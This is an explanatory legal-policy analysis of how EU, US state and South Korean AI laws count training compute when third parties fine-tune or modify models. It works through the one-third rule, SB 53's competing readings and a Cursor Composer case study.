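But the distinction gives original providers an advantage with older models. In the Commission's view, the August 2027 deadline for models on the market before August 2025 covers a model's entire life cycle. Bird & Bird notes that this is important for original providers who keep modifying such models. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply from August 2025 to a third party that significantly changes an older model. The developer of a 2024 model could therefore double the model's training compute and still have until 2027 to comply, while a start-up that modified the same model using 40%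 of its original training compute would have duties for the modification as soon as it released the result.

It can also be hard to tell who modified a model. Many model companies offer fine-tuning through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software use a model on the company's servers. Suppose an insurer uploads two million letters about claims. The model company's software trains a separate version of the model on them, and the insurer can send questions to this version but never receives a copy.

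The Commission would decide such cases individually. It suggests that control of the model's weights, which are most of its parameters, may be an important factor. In the insurer's case, the model company controls the weights, which suggests that it is the provider. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later AI Office document also links responsibility to how much the model was modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. But the insurer chose the data, decided what the model should learn and may sell the result under its own name.

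If the model company counts as the modifier, no amount of training through the API can create a new model. The company would also seem to remain responsible for thousands of private versions it has never examined. If the insurer counts as the modifier, it has to compare the compute it used with a figure that the model company may refuse to disclose. This wouldn't matter in practice for the insurer, because two million letters of 500 tokens each total a billion tokens, far too few to meet the criterion, but it would be a problem for a customer that used the same service for a long run of reinforcement learning.

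### Modifications that add up

The one-third rule works best when one company modifies a model once. Suppose company B downloads the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP model, adds 30% to its training compute and publishes the result. Company C downloads B's version and adds another 30%:

After B: 1.3 × (7.2 × 10^23) = 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP

After C: 1.3 × (9.4 × 10^23) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The final model has had 69% more training compute than the model B started from. B is below the one-third threshold. Whether C is below it depends on what "original model" means. C added 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 30% of the compute used to train the version it downloaded but 39% of the compute used to train the model B started from.

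The Commission has not addressed such chains. Since B never became a provider, its version is arguably still the first developer's model, and C should compare its compute with the first developer's. But the rule is meant to identify companies that make a significant change, and C changed B's version. C may not know how much compute B added. If each company may compare its compute with that of the version it modified, three companies can more than double a model's training compute without any of them meeting the criterion.

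A single company can also modify a model in stages. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether modifications over time count together, and advises companies to keep a running total. This is good advice, because the Commission would presumably add the stages up. Otherwise a company that planned to add 40% could release the model after the first 20%, add the rest later, and never meet the criterion. Cursor's *Composer* page describes releasing improved versions several times a day, trained on its users' interactions, and none of these updates could come close to a third on its own.

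Another problem is that a modification using less than one-third of the original compute can still push the total past the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The addition is 22% of the original compute, but the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The draft's combined test covered this case if the modifier knew or should have known the original figure, but the final guidelines contain no such test.

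However, the Act's presumption still covers the modified model, so the model appears to belong in the systemic-risk class. It may have no provider to carry out the duties, because the modifier's compute is below the one-third mark and the original developer's model never crossed the systemic-risk threshold.

The Commission's best response would be that moving a model into the systemic-risk class is itself a significant change in systemic risk, so the modifier becomes a provider despite the 22%. The modifier could reply that the extra training barely improved the model and that a compute total is not a risk. The Commission's argument is probably stronger, because if the modifier doesn't assess the finished model's systemic risks, nobody will, which was the AI Office's original concern. A modifier in this position would be wise to contact the AI Office before releasing the model.

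### Two estimates in one ratio

The one-third rule depends on two compute figures, and the Commission allows developers a margin of error of 30% on each. If the original developer overestimated its compute and the modifier underestimated its own, the true ratio is higher than the reported one by a factor of up to

1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.86.

If the errors go the other way, the true ratio could be as low as 0.7 / 1.3 ≈ 0.54 times the reported one. A modifier that reports exactly a third might therefore have used anywhere from 18% to 62% of the original compute. For the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP model, the modifier can be sure it is below the threshold only if it estimates that it added less than about 2.7 trillion tokens, and sure it is above the threshold only if it estimates more than about 9.3 trillion.

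Modifiers usually know their own compute quite well, so most of the uncertainty comes from the figure for the original model. If the modifier's figure is exact, the doubtful range shrinks to between 23% and 43%.

Modifiers can often avoid much of the error by calculating both figures the same way. If the original developer and the modifier both trained every parameter of the same model, the ratio depends only on the number of tokens, and any mistake in the parameter count cancels out. For example, putting Kimi K2.5's full parameter count into the formula would overstate both figures by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged. This does not work if the modifier mainly used reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes into producing attempts at tasks.

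Commenting on the draft, Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said it was unclear how the Commission planned to audit the compute used for training. The final rule makes such an audit harder because the Commission now has to check the records of both the company that modified the model and the original developer, which may be outside the EU and have no interest in a dispute about someone else's model.

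### Cursor's Composer models

In July 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to meet its criterion, which it described as primarily forward-looking. The known cases supported this. Erben and colleagues estimated that later training accounted for about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute, so even that model would have been below the one-third threshold if a different company had done the later training.

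Less than a year later, Cursor was well above the one-third threshold. Cursor's *Composer* page states that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% is the compute behind Kimi K2.5, Cursor used about 5.7 times the original model's training compute, or 17 times the threshold.

Cursor does not explain how it counted. Its total may include work that the Commission would leave out, such as generating synthetic training tasks, of which Cursor used 25 times as many for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. It is also unclear whether the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning belong in the ordinary count. But the result doesn't depend much on these details. Cursor used 85 units of compute for every 15 used to train Kimi, and the threshold is a third of Kimi's compute, or 5 units. The Commission would have to exclude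 about 94% of Cursor's compute to bring it down to that level.

Cursor itself clearly modified the model. The Cursor technical report on Composer 2 describes how the company updated all the parameters and sent the new ones to Fireworks AI, which ran the model during reinforcement learning. The insurer's case differs because the customer never controls the weights.

The change in capabilities also looks significant, although the evidence is uneven. On CursorBench, Cursor's own set of programming tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, also public, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor tested it but 73.0 according to Moonshot, so the improvement may have been very small.

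These duties apply only to providers of general-purpose models, however much compute they use. Cursor's best argument would therefore be that Composer is no longer general-purpose, because Cursor specialized it entirely in coding. But Composer also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web. Cursor also started from a general-purpose model, and making a model better at one thing isn't enough to remove its generality. Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only in its own products, but the Commission considers a model to be on the market when its provider builds it into an application available in the EU.

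Cursor is therefore probably the provider of a general-purpose model. It might even be the provider of one with systemic risk. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion parameters in use for each token, that comes to

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

Moonshot used more compute to turn K2 into K2.5. If the two stages together account for 15% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, the total is at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold for the systemic-risk presumption. The estimate is rough because it combines a second-hand token count with a percentage whose basis is unknown, but it shows how a modifier could move a model into the systemic-risk class even though the original was well below the threshold. If the estimate is right and Composer 2.5 is general-purpose,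 Cursor had to notify the Commission, though it could have tried to rebut the presumption.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have said publicly whether it considers Cursor a provider. The question may not arise for Cursor's next model, which it is training from scratch with SpaceXAI using ten times as much total compute. The one-third rule applies only to modifications, so whoever places that model on the EU market under its own name will be its provider.

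## Fine-tuning and the 10^26 FLOP line in United States law

American lawmakers have mostly used a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. President Biden's executive order, a vetoed California bill and the laws that California and New York have since enacted all use it, but they differ in how they treat fine-tuning. None of them sets a threshold for modifications relative to the original model's compute, as the EU's one-third rule does.

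### Two short-lived federal thresholds

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to tell the federal government about their training plans, their measures to protect model weights from theft, and their red-teaming results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed technical conditions.

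The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a developer could have used this gap to avoid reporting. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and wants a better one. If it trains a new model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, it has to report. If it instead trains its existing model with another 3 × 10^25 operations, the total is the same, but it can argue that the extra training is fine-tuning and doesn't count.

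Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning whenever it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They chose this figure because fine-tuning improved language models' performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of that compute. A 2% improvement is little evidence that a model has become dangerous, but the 15% rule only determines which operations go into the total. A modified model would still have to exceed 10^26 operations before anyone had to report it.

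The problem stayed theoretical because no known model had crossed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The same month, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that also used the 10^26 figure. It would have required a license to export the weights of a model above that line, unless the developer had published them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before companies had to comply. Since then, the compute thresholds with legal force in the United States have come from state laws.

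### Separate lines for training and fine-tuning in SB 1047

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. It is no longer a live proposal, but it dealt with modifiers more explicitly than any American law does now. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws, a model was a "covered model" if a developer created it in either of these ways:

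- by training it with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million
- by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

The developer had to reasonably assess the cost, using the average market price of cloud computing when the training began. A company that crossed the fine-tuning line became a developer with the same duties as one that had trained a model from scratch.

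At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $21 million, so any company that meets the compute condition for fine-tuning also meets the cost condition. But a new model trained with just over 10^26 operations would not be covered, because it costs only about $70 million, and its developer would have to use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. Real cloud prices were probably higher, which would bring the dollar and compute thresholds for new models closer together. As chips became cheaper, though, the dollar thresholds would gradually have replaced the compute thresholds in determining which models were covered.

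Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, defended the dollar amounts by saying they would exempt most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30% of the original compute for a model that only just qualified as covered, close to the EU's one-third. Because the threshold was fixed, the percentage falls as models grow. It is under 7% for Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. SB 1047 would therefore have made some modifiers of the largest models responsible for using much less compute than the EU's criterion requires.

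The fine-tuning line applied only if the original model was covered. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^25. The original is below 10^26, so the fine-tuning line doesn't apply. The total is 1.4 × 10^26, but the bill did not specify whether a model's training included compute that a different company had used. The company that modified the model could have argued that it was responsible for only 5 × 10^25 operations, and that nobody had trained a covered model.

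### Smaller modifications and the original developer

SB 1047 left responsibility for smaller modifications with the original developer through a category called the "covered model derivative". This category included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, copies changed by methods other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

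A firm that downloaded an open covered model and spent $200,000 training it to stop refusing dangerous requests would not have become a developer under the bill. Before training began, the original developer would have had to describe in its safety protocol how it would test the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause such harm.

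A good argument for this arrangement is that the original developer has the money and expertise to test a model and can act before anyone downloads the weights. A law that put these duties on small modifiers would have to cover thousands of people, many of them anonymous. But the arrangement is demanding for developers of open models, who cannot supervise what strangers do with their work. The bill reduced this burden somewhat by requiring reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and by applying the duty to be able to shut a model down only to copies the developer controlled.

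A company that fine-tuned a model above the line took on its own duties, and its model no longer counted as a derivative. The original developer kept some responsibility, because its protocol also had to address the risk that someone would use its model to create another covered model.

The definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Under a literal reading, the $200,000 modification was too cheap to make the copy a derivative, so the original developer had no duty to guard against it as one. The same reading also makes a copy a derivative after $12 million of harmless fine-tuning. One would expect the reverse, since the bill left cheap modifications with the original developer.

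Supporters read it differently. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, understood cheaper fine-tunes to remain the original developer's responsibility. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized, had the 3 × 10^25 threshold without the $10 million condition. Legislators presumably added the dollar amount to both definitions, although it made sense in only one. A court might have corrected the mistake, but the governor vetoed the bill.

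### Newsom's objection to size

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to basing regulation on the cost and amount of computation. He thought focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

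A compute threshold can be a useful filter even if some dangerous models fall below it. The possibility that small models are dangerous is a reason to add rules for them, not to exempt the largest models. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models may pose significant risks, and they expect other regulation to address part of this problem. They think most requirements in a complete system of AI law should not depend on training compute.

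The governor's complaint about use is harder to dismiss, because the same model can draft a birthday message or help operate a power station. But a developer often cannot know what its customers will do with a model, and if it publishes the weights, it cannot know at all. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argues that regulating use instead would let companies build dangerous systems carelessly and then place restrictions on users that nobody could enforce. This is persuasive for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but less so for harms like a biased hiring decision, where the employer chooses how to use the model and a regulator can hold the employer responsible.

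Some duties in SB 1047, including annual audits and the ability to carry out a full shutdown, depended only on the numerical thresholds. These duties went further than the notification and testing that Heim and Koessler think a crude proxy for risk can justify. The ban on release avoided this problem because it depended on an assessment of the model's actual risk.

Newsom then convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and they partly disagreed with him. They published their conclusions in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group thought training compute might be the "most attractive option" for deciding which models to regulate. The group warned against thresholds based on a developer's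 characteristics, such as its number of employees, because these could miss important companies. Three months later, Newsom signed a law that used the same compute figure as the bill he had vetoed and added a threshold based on the developer's revenue.

### A cumulative count in SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It omits SB 1047's dollar amounts for training, its separate threshold for fine-tuning and its category of derivatives.

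The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This closes the loophole in the executive order. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model.

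Every "frontier developer" must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report catastrophic risks.

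The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

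SB 53 lacks the EU's detailed rules for counting compute. It does not specify whether to include compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a teacher model. Curl (2025) points out in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that a company could train a large teacher and distill it into a smaller student with similar abilities but far less training compute. If the teacher's training does not count, the student may be outside the law. The company would still be a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the student.

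### Whether a small modifier is a frontier developer

Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a hotel chain fine-tunes it on guest emails with 10^21 operations. The fine-tuning adds 0.0005% to the model's training compute. Whether the chain is now a frontier developer depends on how two definitions in SB 53 interact.

On the wide reading, the chain is a frontier developer because it has trained a model whose total compute is above 10^26 FLOP. The count includes "the original training run", and the definition does not state that the same company must have carried it out. Curl thinks the statute seems to require modifiers to include the base model's compute. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative, but does not discuss a change of developer.

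The narrow reading relies on the definition of a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The chain has used only 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the required amount. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, concluded from this wording that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. A reader replied that the bill contained no such exemption and asked why a modifier's compute count would leave out the original training run.

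The words "the person has used" do not completely exempt companies that modify models. Even on the narrow reading, a company that used more than 10^26 operations of its own to modify a model would be a frontier developer. The words also don't settle which reading is correct. They would be almost redundant on the wide reading, since anyone who finished training a frontier model would automatically meet the condition. But they may be there to cover training runs that a developer has begun but not finished, which would explain "intends to use".

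Other parts of the statute support the narrow reading more clearly. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also told California's Department of Technology to advise on how to keep the definition of a frontier developer limited to those "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must review the definition of a frontier model separately, which suggests that working on a frontier model does not by itself make a company a frontier developer. A hotel chain that fine-tunes a chatbot is plainly not at the frontier of AI development.

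The two definitions are probably best read as separate tests. On that reading, the modified model is a frontier model because of its cumulative compute, but the chain isn't a frontier developer because only its own compute counts toward that definition. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on this. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

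### Consequences of each reading

The wide reading would make many companies frontier developers. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might qualify, even though its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. That would depend on the training compute of the version it used, which Airbnb would need to know. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.

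A small company would notice little difference in practice. The civil penalties in SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to *large* frontier developers. If a five-person firm wrongly thought it was exempt and didn't publish a transparency report, it would break the law, but the state could not collect this penalty from it. An employee could still sue if the firm retaliated against them for making a protected report.

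The companies with the most at stake are therefore large businesses outside the AI industry. The revenue threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. Out of Control cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. On the wide reading, any of them could need a full framework for catastrophic risk after a few hours of fine-tuning.

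The narrow reading covers too few companies. Curl warns that Cursor and other companies that build on open models could deploy systems with near-frontier abilities and limited oversight. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a modifier could spend almost $70 million on further training before it became a frontier developer. Composer 2.5 may be below the line on either reading, if its total is close to the rough estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But the narrow reading would also exclude a company that added, say, 5 × 10^25 operations to a model already trained with 2 × 10^26. SB 1047 would have treated that company as a developer in its own right.

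The original developer would not necessarily have to publish a transparency report for a version that someone else modified. *Out of Control* warned that the developer might have to update its report whenever a stranger modified its model. That concern seems exaggerated, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a model, and the original developer does not deploy the stranger's version. A heavily modified frontier model could therefore reach the public without a transparency report from anyone.

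A group of companies might also exploit the narrow reading. If one subsidiary trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another added 6 × 10^25 more, the total would exceed 10^26, but neither subsidiary would have used that much itself. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies but has no matching rule for their compute. A court would probably be skeptical of an arrangement whose only purpose was to avoid the law.

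Curl proposes a compromise: a model's compute count would be cumulative, but only companies with a substantial AI development business could be frontier developers. That would exclude Airbnb and include Google, Microsoft and probably Cursor. Somebody would then have to decide how much AI work is substantial, and a compute threshold is supposed to avoid that sort of judgment. Curl suggests that the Department of Technology could make the change, but SB 53 only allows it to recommend one to the legislature.

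### New York's discarded rule on distillation

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) originally defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. A model distilled from one of these also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

The bill defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the clause would have covered some models trained with less than a tenth of the threshold compute. This rests on the reasonable assumption that a smaller model is also dangerous if it closely reproduces the capabilities of a dangerous one.

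But the clause covered fewer developers than it seemed to, because the Act's duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's frontier model would have had no duties, even though the result counted as a frontier model. The clause mainly affected large laboratories that distilled their own models, though it could also apply to a company whose distilled models had a combined cost of over $100 million.

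The clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

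The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions almost word for word. The amended version drops the clause on distillation and the $100 million conditions. A distilled model is now a frontier model only if its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, and the Act, like SB 53, does not specify whether the teacher's training counts. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), which the site checked on 10 November.

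New York copied the definitions along with their uncertainty about modifiers, and a mistake could cost more there. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. If it fails to file, the regulator can fine it $1,000 a day. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act's main duties and $3 million for later ones. On the wide reading, a retailer with $600 million in revenue could be subject to all of these requirements and penalties because it had fine-tuned an open model.

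Unlike SB 53, the New York law defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". That would make it harder for two subsidiaries to divide a training run. It might also cover two independent companies that plan a model together, but probably not a company that only downloads and modifies another company's published model.

New York also has a better way than California to settle what its definitions mean, because the Act authorizes a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules that implement it. Cooley notes that California's law gives its agency no similar power. The New York office could issue a rule explaining whose compute a modifier must count. That rule would not bind a California court, but companies in California would probably pay attention to it.

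### Definitions without a rebuttal

Both states make 10^26 operations part of a definition, so a developer above that threshold cannot avoid coverage by showing that its model performs poorly. Neither state can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, as the European Commission can. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that it might then need to pass another law.

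The lack of a rebuttal matters less than it would in the EU because the duties are lighter. Neither law requires a developer to obtain approval before releasing a model. A large developer with an inefficient, harmless model has to publish a framework and a risk assessment, but the assessment can report that the risk is low. The paperwork probably costs little compared with a training run of $70 million or more. Requiring it of the hotel chain would be much harder to justify, which is another reason to prefer the narrow reading.

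A state that wants to penalize a developer has to prove the compute count, but the developer's required filings may not include it. California's transparency report doesn't have to give a compute figure, whereas the EU's notification does. New York requires developers to disclose names, addresses, owners and contacts, although the regulator may ask for more. A company that modifies a model therefore can't rely on these state filings for the original model's compute count either. It might infer from the existence of a transparency report that the original model used more than 10^26 operations, but not how many more.

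### Keeping the figure up to date

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time for training efficiency at 16 months. At that rate, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take an eighth as many four years later, or about 1.3 × 10^25. It would then fall below the threshold, while older, less efficient models would still be covered.

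Growing training budgets are an argument for raising the threshold instead, because more models cross it each year, as with the EU's threshold. A legislature could therefore have reason to raise or lower the figure.

| Instrument | Compute figure | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | The Secretary of Commerce could set new conditions |
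| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | A state agency could set new figures for 2027 onward |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature must amend the law |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature must amend the law |

SB 1047 was the more flexible of the two California measures. It would have let a state agency change both compute figures by regulation, and the original figures would have stayed in force if the agency did nothing. The dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

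Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature. It must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year. The law directs it to prefer definitions that are simple to apply, can be verified by outsiders and let a company know before training whether it will be covered. The wide reading does badly on all three criteria because a modifier often cannot find out how much compute the original developer used. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

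New York's regulator must use its annual reports, which begin in 2028, to recommend any changes. It probably cannot change the number itself by rule, because a rule that implements a statute cannot normally contradict it.

The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the California working group's draft, argued that any threshold will eventually become obsolete and that lawmakers should make definitions quick and easy to update. Both states have chosen a slower process, which protects developers from sudden changes by an agency. However, a legislature may take a year or more to act on advice based on the previous year's models.

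### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt both laws, which would then no longer apply to the extent that they overlap or conflict with federal law. SB 53 explicitly provides for this. In March 2026 Cooley reported that the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, but that the California and New York laws remained in force until Congress or the courts acted. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have pre-empted them.

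The effect on companies that modify models would depend on what a federal law put in place of the state rules. If Congress pre-empted those rules without setting a threshold, the United States would have no general compute threshold for developers. If it did set one, the law could also settle whose compute counts toward it. A federal threshold would influence California even without pre-emption, because the Department of Technology must align its recommendations with a federal definition where that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

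## The same modification under each law

South Korea uses the same threshold as California and New York, 10^26 FLOP, but safety duties apply to a system above it only if the system also meets two other conditions. The threshold is in a decree that took effect with the country's AI Basic Act on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

### South Korea's three conditions

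Korean AI law has four layers: the Act, the decree, ministerial notices and guidelines. Only the guidelines are non-binding, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Article 32 of the Act covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds "a certain standard", as Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) puts it, and the decree supplies the number. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), from a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, lists the conditions a system must meet:

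- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- Its developer built it, and its operator runs it, with the most advanced AI technology.
- It poses a risk of widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The government revised the decree in July 2026, mainly to address public procurement and support for users and start-ups, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). The revision apparently kept the three conditions, because the journalist 김 still listed them in November in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026).

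A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks from development to operation, prepare for safety incidents and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025), a company that breaches its safety duties risks this fine only if it ignores a corrective order.

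The duties may not apply to anyone yet. ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026) reported that a ministry official said in January 2026 that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released a year earlier, used more than four times the threshold compute. Unless the ministry doubted such estimates, it must have thought that every model above the compute threshold failed one of the other two conditions. Grok-3 may no longer have counted as the most advanced technology, but some of the models that had overtaken it presumably used as much compute. The official described the duty as preparation for far more powerful systems, which suggests that the ministry reads the third condition very narrowly.

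### Two Korean tests for modifiers

Under the ministry's guidelines, responsibility can pass to a company that substantially modifies a system. *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen) lists the guidelines' examples, which include retraining at least a third of the parameters, fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risks, changing its architecture, and deploying it in a new environment that expands its use.

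The one-third threshold in the Korean guidelines applies to the share of parameters changed, while the EU's applies to training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters, even if the company has only a few thousand examples, and can take just an afternoon. A common cheaper method trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, even if training lasts for weeks.

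The ministry took a different approach in a draft notice that BSA commented on in August 2026. Under the draft, a company takes on all the Article 32 duties if it substantially modifies an AI and the modification brings the AI within the three conditions. Any training-related computation counts towards the 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and data preparation, but a company may leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. The draft defines neither a substantial modification nor a substantial contribution.

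BSA also objects to the division of responsibility. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^25. The second company would have to assess risks that arose during the original training, although it has never seen the training data or the developer's test results. The developer would have no obligations under Article 32, because its own model was below the threshold.

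BSA proposes limiting the modifier's duties to the risks of its own modification. This would be fairer to the modifier, but it could leave nobody responsible for assessing the finished model. It would be better to make the original developer share its documentation, as the EU does for high-risk systems.

It is also unclear whether the duties attach to a model or to each system that contains it. BSA points out that companies may build hundreds of applications on one model. It is unclear whether the ministry has since finalised the notice. A working group set up in March 2026 is expected to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion.

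No other country appears to have a binding compute threshold as of early December 2026. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the United Kingdom's emerging rules as non-statutory. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that used training compute as one criterion for "critical AI", but China does not appear to have enacted it. 김 reports that Australia has announced a law on frontier AI but has not yet said which models it will cover.

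### The rules side by side

| Law | Figure | What counts | Legal force | Rebuttal | Modifiers | How the figure changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, plus certain kinds of output | Compute that directly contributes to updating parameters | Indicative criterion | Evidence about the model's generality can outweigh it | The one-third rule applies | Commission revises its guidelines |
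| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Cumulative compute, including the original model's | Presumption in the Act | Yes | Duties fall on a modifier that becomes a provider | Delegated act |
| EU, one-third rule | A third of the original model's compute | The modifier's compute, compared with the original developer's | Indicative criterion | Evidence about the size of the change can outweigh it | Modifier becomes a provider | Commission revises its guidelines |
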